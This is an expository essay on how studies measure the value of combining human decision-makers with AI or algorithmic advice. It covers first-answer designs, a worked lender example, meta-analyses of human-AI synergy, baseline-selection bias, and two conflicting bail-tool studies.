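Many laboratory studies record a person's own decision just before showing the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which follows this usual procedure, participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and gave a final answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues studied whether people follow advice when they should, and tested with 200 participants how explanations affect this.

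With both answers, researchers can count how often people dropped a wrong answer for good advice and a right answer for bad advice. Each case serves as its own comparison, so differences between cases don't affect the comparison. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* adds that researchers can use the first answers to calculate how well someone could do by combining them optimally with the AI's recommendations.

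But the first answer may differ from a real unaided decision. Someone who knows that advice is coming may put in less effort, and someone who has used the AI for months still has the habits they formed while using it. The final answer also benefits from a second look at the case, so some of the improvement might have happened without any advice. Researchers could measure how much by having a separate group reconsider its answers without seeing the AI's advice.

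Committing to an answer can also change how people use the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's output along with the X-ray, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A first-answer study could therefore underestimate how much the same AI would influence people who see its output immediately.

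More influence is not necessarily better. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its advice immediately did only slightly better than the others, because they also followed it when it was wrong. According to the paper's summary of earlier experiments with laypeople, one found that asking people for their own answer first slightly improved accuracy, another found no difference, and a third found that it made people rely less on wrong advice.

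To decide whether to ask officers for a first answer, the lender would have to assign the two interfaces at random and compare the results of the final decisions. If it kept the first-answer version, it would also record something close to H, the unaided decision, for every application. It could use that record to decide when to show a recommendation, but not to judge whether adopting the algorithm was a good idea, because the record would come from officers who use the algorithm every day.

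## How does the choice of comparison change the verdict?

The invented lender's officer, algorithm and 1,000 applicants can support at least five verdicts on human discretion.

| Measure | Answer | Verdict it seems to support |
|---|---|---|
| Officer with the algorithm, against the algorithm as issued | +$50 per applicant | The officer's judgement is valuable |
| Officer with the algorithm, against the rate-matched algorithm | +$30 per applicant | The officer helps, but a stricter cut-off would do part of the job |
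| Officer with the algorithm, against the officer alone | +$20 per applicant | The algorithm helps |
| Right to override, after review at $60 a file | −$10 per applicant | The lender should stop reviewing files |
| Share of overrides that were right | 54% | The officer hardly beats a coin toss |

All five figures are correct. The +50, +30 and +20 differ only in the policy used as the comparison. The −10 includes the cost of the officer's time, and the 54 percent is calculated as if a default were no worse than a lost customer.

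Review costs also change which policy earns the most. If the officer needs $60 of time per file with or without the algorithm, the officer earns 270 with it and 250 without it, while the algorithm alone earns 280. The algorithm still adds 20 to what the officer earns, because the officer's time costs the same in both cases.

### A gain and a loss from the same experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input.

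Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g to combine tests with different scales. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than people or AI alone, whichever did better (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be 6.4 points better than people alone and 2.3 points worse than the better of the two. A report could truthfully describe the same results as a gain or a loss, depending on the comparison.

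The average loss of −0.23 mixes two comparisons, because each result is measured against whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Where the AI did better, the result is V(D) − V(A), which averaged −0.54. Where people did better, it is V(D) − V(H), which averaged +0.46, and V(D) − V(A) must have been higher still because the AI did worse than the people. An organisation deciding whether to let people override its algorithm therefore learns little from the −0.23 until it knows which of them performs better alone.

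Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. In identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than following it every time. A possible explanation for the difference is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

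### Why the better of the two is a demanding rival

If "max" means the larger of two values, the comparison is:

V(D) − max[V(A), V(H)]

This always equals the smaller of V(D) − V(A) and V(D) − V(H), so the score is positive only if the combination does better than both the algorithm alone and the human alone. The lender's officer gets a positive score, earning 330 with the algorithm against 310 for the better of the two alone. In the earlier variation where only 6 of the 60 refused applicants would have defaulted, the algorithm alone earns 350. The officer with the algorithm then earns 20 more than the officer alone but 20 less than the algorithm alone, the same pattern as in the meta-analysis.

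The argument for comparing against the better of the two alone is that an organisation would otherwise use that one. But the organisation has to know which one is better and be legally allowed to use it. Suppose the lender would choose between the algorithm alone and the officer alone based on a small pilot, and would choose wrongly a fifth of the time. The choice is then worth 0.8 × 310 + 0.2 × 280 = 304 on average, and the officer with the algorithm is ahead by 26 rather than 20.

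Choosing the baseline after seeing the results also biases the comparison. Suppose people alone, the AI alone and the two together are each right 70 percent of the time, and a study estimates each figure from a separate sample with a standard error of 3 points. Over many such studies, the combination will average 70 percent, but the higher of the two solo scores will average about 71.7 percent because it is usually inflated by chance. If each study uses that higher score as its baseline, combining people with AI will appear to reduce accuracy by about 1.7 points on average, when it actually has no effect. The bias disappears when one baseline is far more accurate than the other, because chance no longer determines which scores higher.

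Vaccaro and colleagues choose the rival from each experiment's own averages, so their estimate of −0.23 probably exaggerates the loss. But luck is unlikely to explain all of it. If all three policies were equally good and each group had 50 participants, the false loss would be only about 0.08 standard deviations. It would reach 0.23 only if each group had about six participants. Evaluators can avoid the bias by naming the rival before the trial, or by using half of the cases to choose it and the other half to make the comparison.

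### Newer evidence and a rebuttal

Most of the AI in those experiments predates current systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone and 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

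The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, fewer than 9 percent of the total, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) notes that research has mostly compared people using AI with people working alone, and adds that such averages can't explain why a combination works. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably out of date. With a stronger model, people using AI would have to outperform a better AI working alone.

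One encouraging result from 2024 did not clearly recur in the newer experiments. In these, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the people were stronger. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses because the experiments differed in many other ways.

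Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers behind it and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases, and gave participants no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 papers included any conditions with such feedback.

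Human-AI combinations scored +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it when compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Berger and colleagues say experiments are needed to settle the question.

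Even if they are right, a loan officer would learn more slowly than a participant who gets the correct answer after every case. Defaults can take months to appear, and the officer never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

A reviewer of an early version of the 2024 paper raised a different objection, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. People supervise algorithms in high-stakes work because they worry about rare, serious errors, which a measure of average performance can miss. Suppose an AI alone makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, of which 19 cost $100 each and one costs $50,000. With a person checking its work, there are 30 mistakes, each costing $100. The AI alone is more accurate by one percentage point, but its mistakes cost $51,900 instead of $3,000. A study that sampled 30 of these cases would have about a 3 percent chance of including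 the $50,000 mistake. In the final paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including for this reason, and recommend measures that weight errors by their cost.

### What an unnecessary bail order costs

Ben-Michael and colleagues did this for the bail trial in Dane County. Let c be the cost of an unnecessary cash bail order, measured in failed releases. If c is 2, one unnecessary bail order is as bad as two failed releases. The cost of a policy is then:

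Cost = failed releases + c × unnecessary bail orders

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 and tested whether the evidence favoured the judge without the tool or the tool alone. In their 2024 preprint, the evidence favoured the judge alone for missed court dates when c was at least 1.63, and for new violent crime when c was at least 0.35. In the 2025 article, the threshold for new crime of any kind is 1.78. Below these thresholds the evidence favoured neither, so the tool alone was not preferred at any value they tried.

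The thresholds are not break-even points. Each marks where a statistical test at the 5 percent level favours the judge even if the missing outcomes are as kind to the tool as they could be. The rough counts for new crime show how this works. They assume, as before, that 58 of the 195 people whom the judge released against the tool's advice reoffended. If x is the unknown number of would-be reoffenders among the 89 people whom the judge treated more harshly than the tool advised, replacing the judge with the tool changes the cost by:

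(x − 58) + c × (48 + x)

| Cost of an unnecessary bail order (c) | None of the 89 would reoffend | 27 of the 89 would | All 89 would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −53 | −24 | +45 |
| 0.5 | −34 | +7 | +100 |
| 1 | −10 | +44 | +168 |
| 2 | +38 | +119 | +305 |

A negative number means the tool does better. In the column most favorable to the tool, the judge does better once c exceeds 58 ÷ 48, or about 1.2. The published threshold is higher partly because it also allows for chance.

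In the column least favorable to the tool, the tool would add 31 failed releases, so the judge would be ahead whatever weight unnecessary bail is given, even zero. The tool was "never preferred" because the missing outcomes always left room for the judge to be better, not because the judge was better at every weight. When c is 0.1, for example, the tool does better as long as no more than 48 of the 89 would have reoffended. The middle column assumes that 30 percent of the 89 would have reoffended, the same rate as among the people the judge released, which is probably too low if the judge was any good at spotting risk.

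The three thresholds also can't be compared directly, because each concerns a different harm. Many people would say that jailing someone unnecessarily is at least twice as bad as a missed court date, which puts their c above 1.63, where the trial favours the judge. The threshold for violent crime is lower, at 0.35, because new violent crimes are rare. But someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary bail order has a c of 0.1, which is still below that threshold, and there the trial favours neither.

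### Why two bail studies seem to disagree

In Dane County, the tool alone would have set more unnecessary bail than the judge. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The studies differ in many ways, so these results are not necessarily opposite answers to the same question.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city | Kind of difference |
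|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | As issued | Matched to each judge's release rate | Choice of estimand |
| Error measure | Unnecessary bail and failed releases, as shares of all arrestees | Misconduct among people released | Choice of estimand |
| Harsher decision | An order for cash bail, even if the arrestee pays | Staying in jail, including for unpaid bail | Choice of estimand |
| Misconduct | Missed court, new crime and violent crime separately | Missed court or new arrest, combined | Choice of estimand |
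| Judges | One heard nearly all cases | 62 | Fact about the place |
| Tool | Public Safety Assessment with a local framework | The city's own points system | Fact about the place |
| Arrestees, courts and laws | Dane County's | The city's | Fact about the place |

The cut-off matters because the Dane County tool was much harsher than the judge. In the 943 cases the judge decided without the tool, it would have set cash bail in 344, and the judge set it in 238. Whatever the missing outcomes are, those 106 extra orders must either apply to people who would have reoffended or be unnecessary. The finding of more unnecessary bail therefore reflects both how strict the tool was and how well it identified who would reoffend, and the published comparison does not separate the two.

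With a rate-matched tool, both kinds of error would rise or fall by the same number, as in the lender's swaps. In Dane County, there was significantly more unnecessary bail but no clear difference in failed releases. A comparison with a rate-matched tool could produce that result only through chance or missing outcomes.

Changing the error measure would also change the Dane County verdict. The judge released 705 people without seeing the tool, and 29.9 percent reoffended. On the same rough counts as before, the tool would have released 599, of whom between 25.5 and 40.4 percent would have reoffended. These records therefore do not show which was better by the city study's measure, the share of released people who offend. (The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues equates this measure with the false negative rate, but that is the share of would-be offenders whom the judge releases.) When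 release rates are equal, however, the policy with less misconduct among the people it releases also sets less unnecessary bail, so how much the error measure matters depends on the cut-off.

Other differences in the table probably matter less. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crime or only violent crime. The judges they studied could see the algorithm's recommendation, so the closest counterpart in Dane County is the judge who saw the tool. Comparing that judge with the tool alone gave much the same result as comparing the unaided judge with the tool alone.

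The number of judges could explain the whole disagreement. About a tenth of the city's judges beat the algorithm, and the one judge in the Dane County trial may be as good as they are. That would be a coincidence if judges in the two places are alike, but the trial cannot rule it out. The Dane County tool may also be worse than the city's, or the county's arrestees may be harder to sort with a points system.

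The studies also differ in how they handle missing outcomes, which is a separate issue from their estimands and locations. Ben-Michael and colleagues use worst-case bounds, while the 90 percent figure relies on extrapolating from the more lenient judges. Under worst-case assumptions, the city's results would be too imprecise to conflict with Dane County's.

The published results cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from each source, because the two studies differ in nearly every respect. The effect of the error measure also depends on the cut-off, so the share of the disagreement that each explains would depend on which one an analyst changed first. The Dane County data are public, so researchers could loosen the cut-off until the tool set bail as often as the judge, then bound the misconduct rate among the people it would release. That would make the estimands more similar, but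 it would not separate the effects of the judge, the tool and the arrestees, because the studies cover only one combination of the three in Dane County and another in the city.
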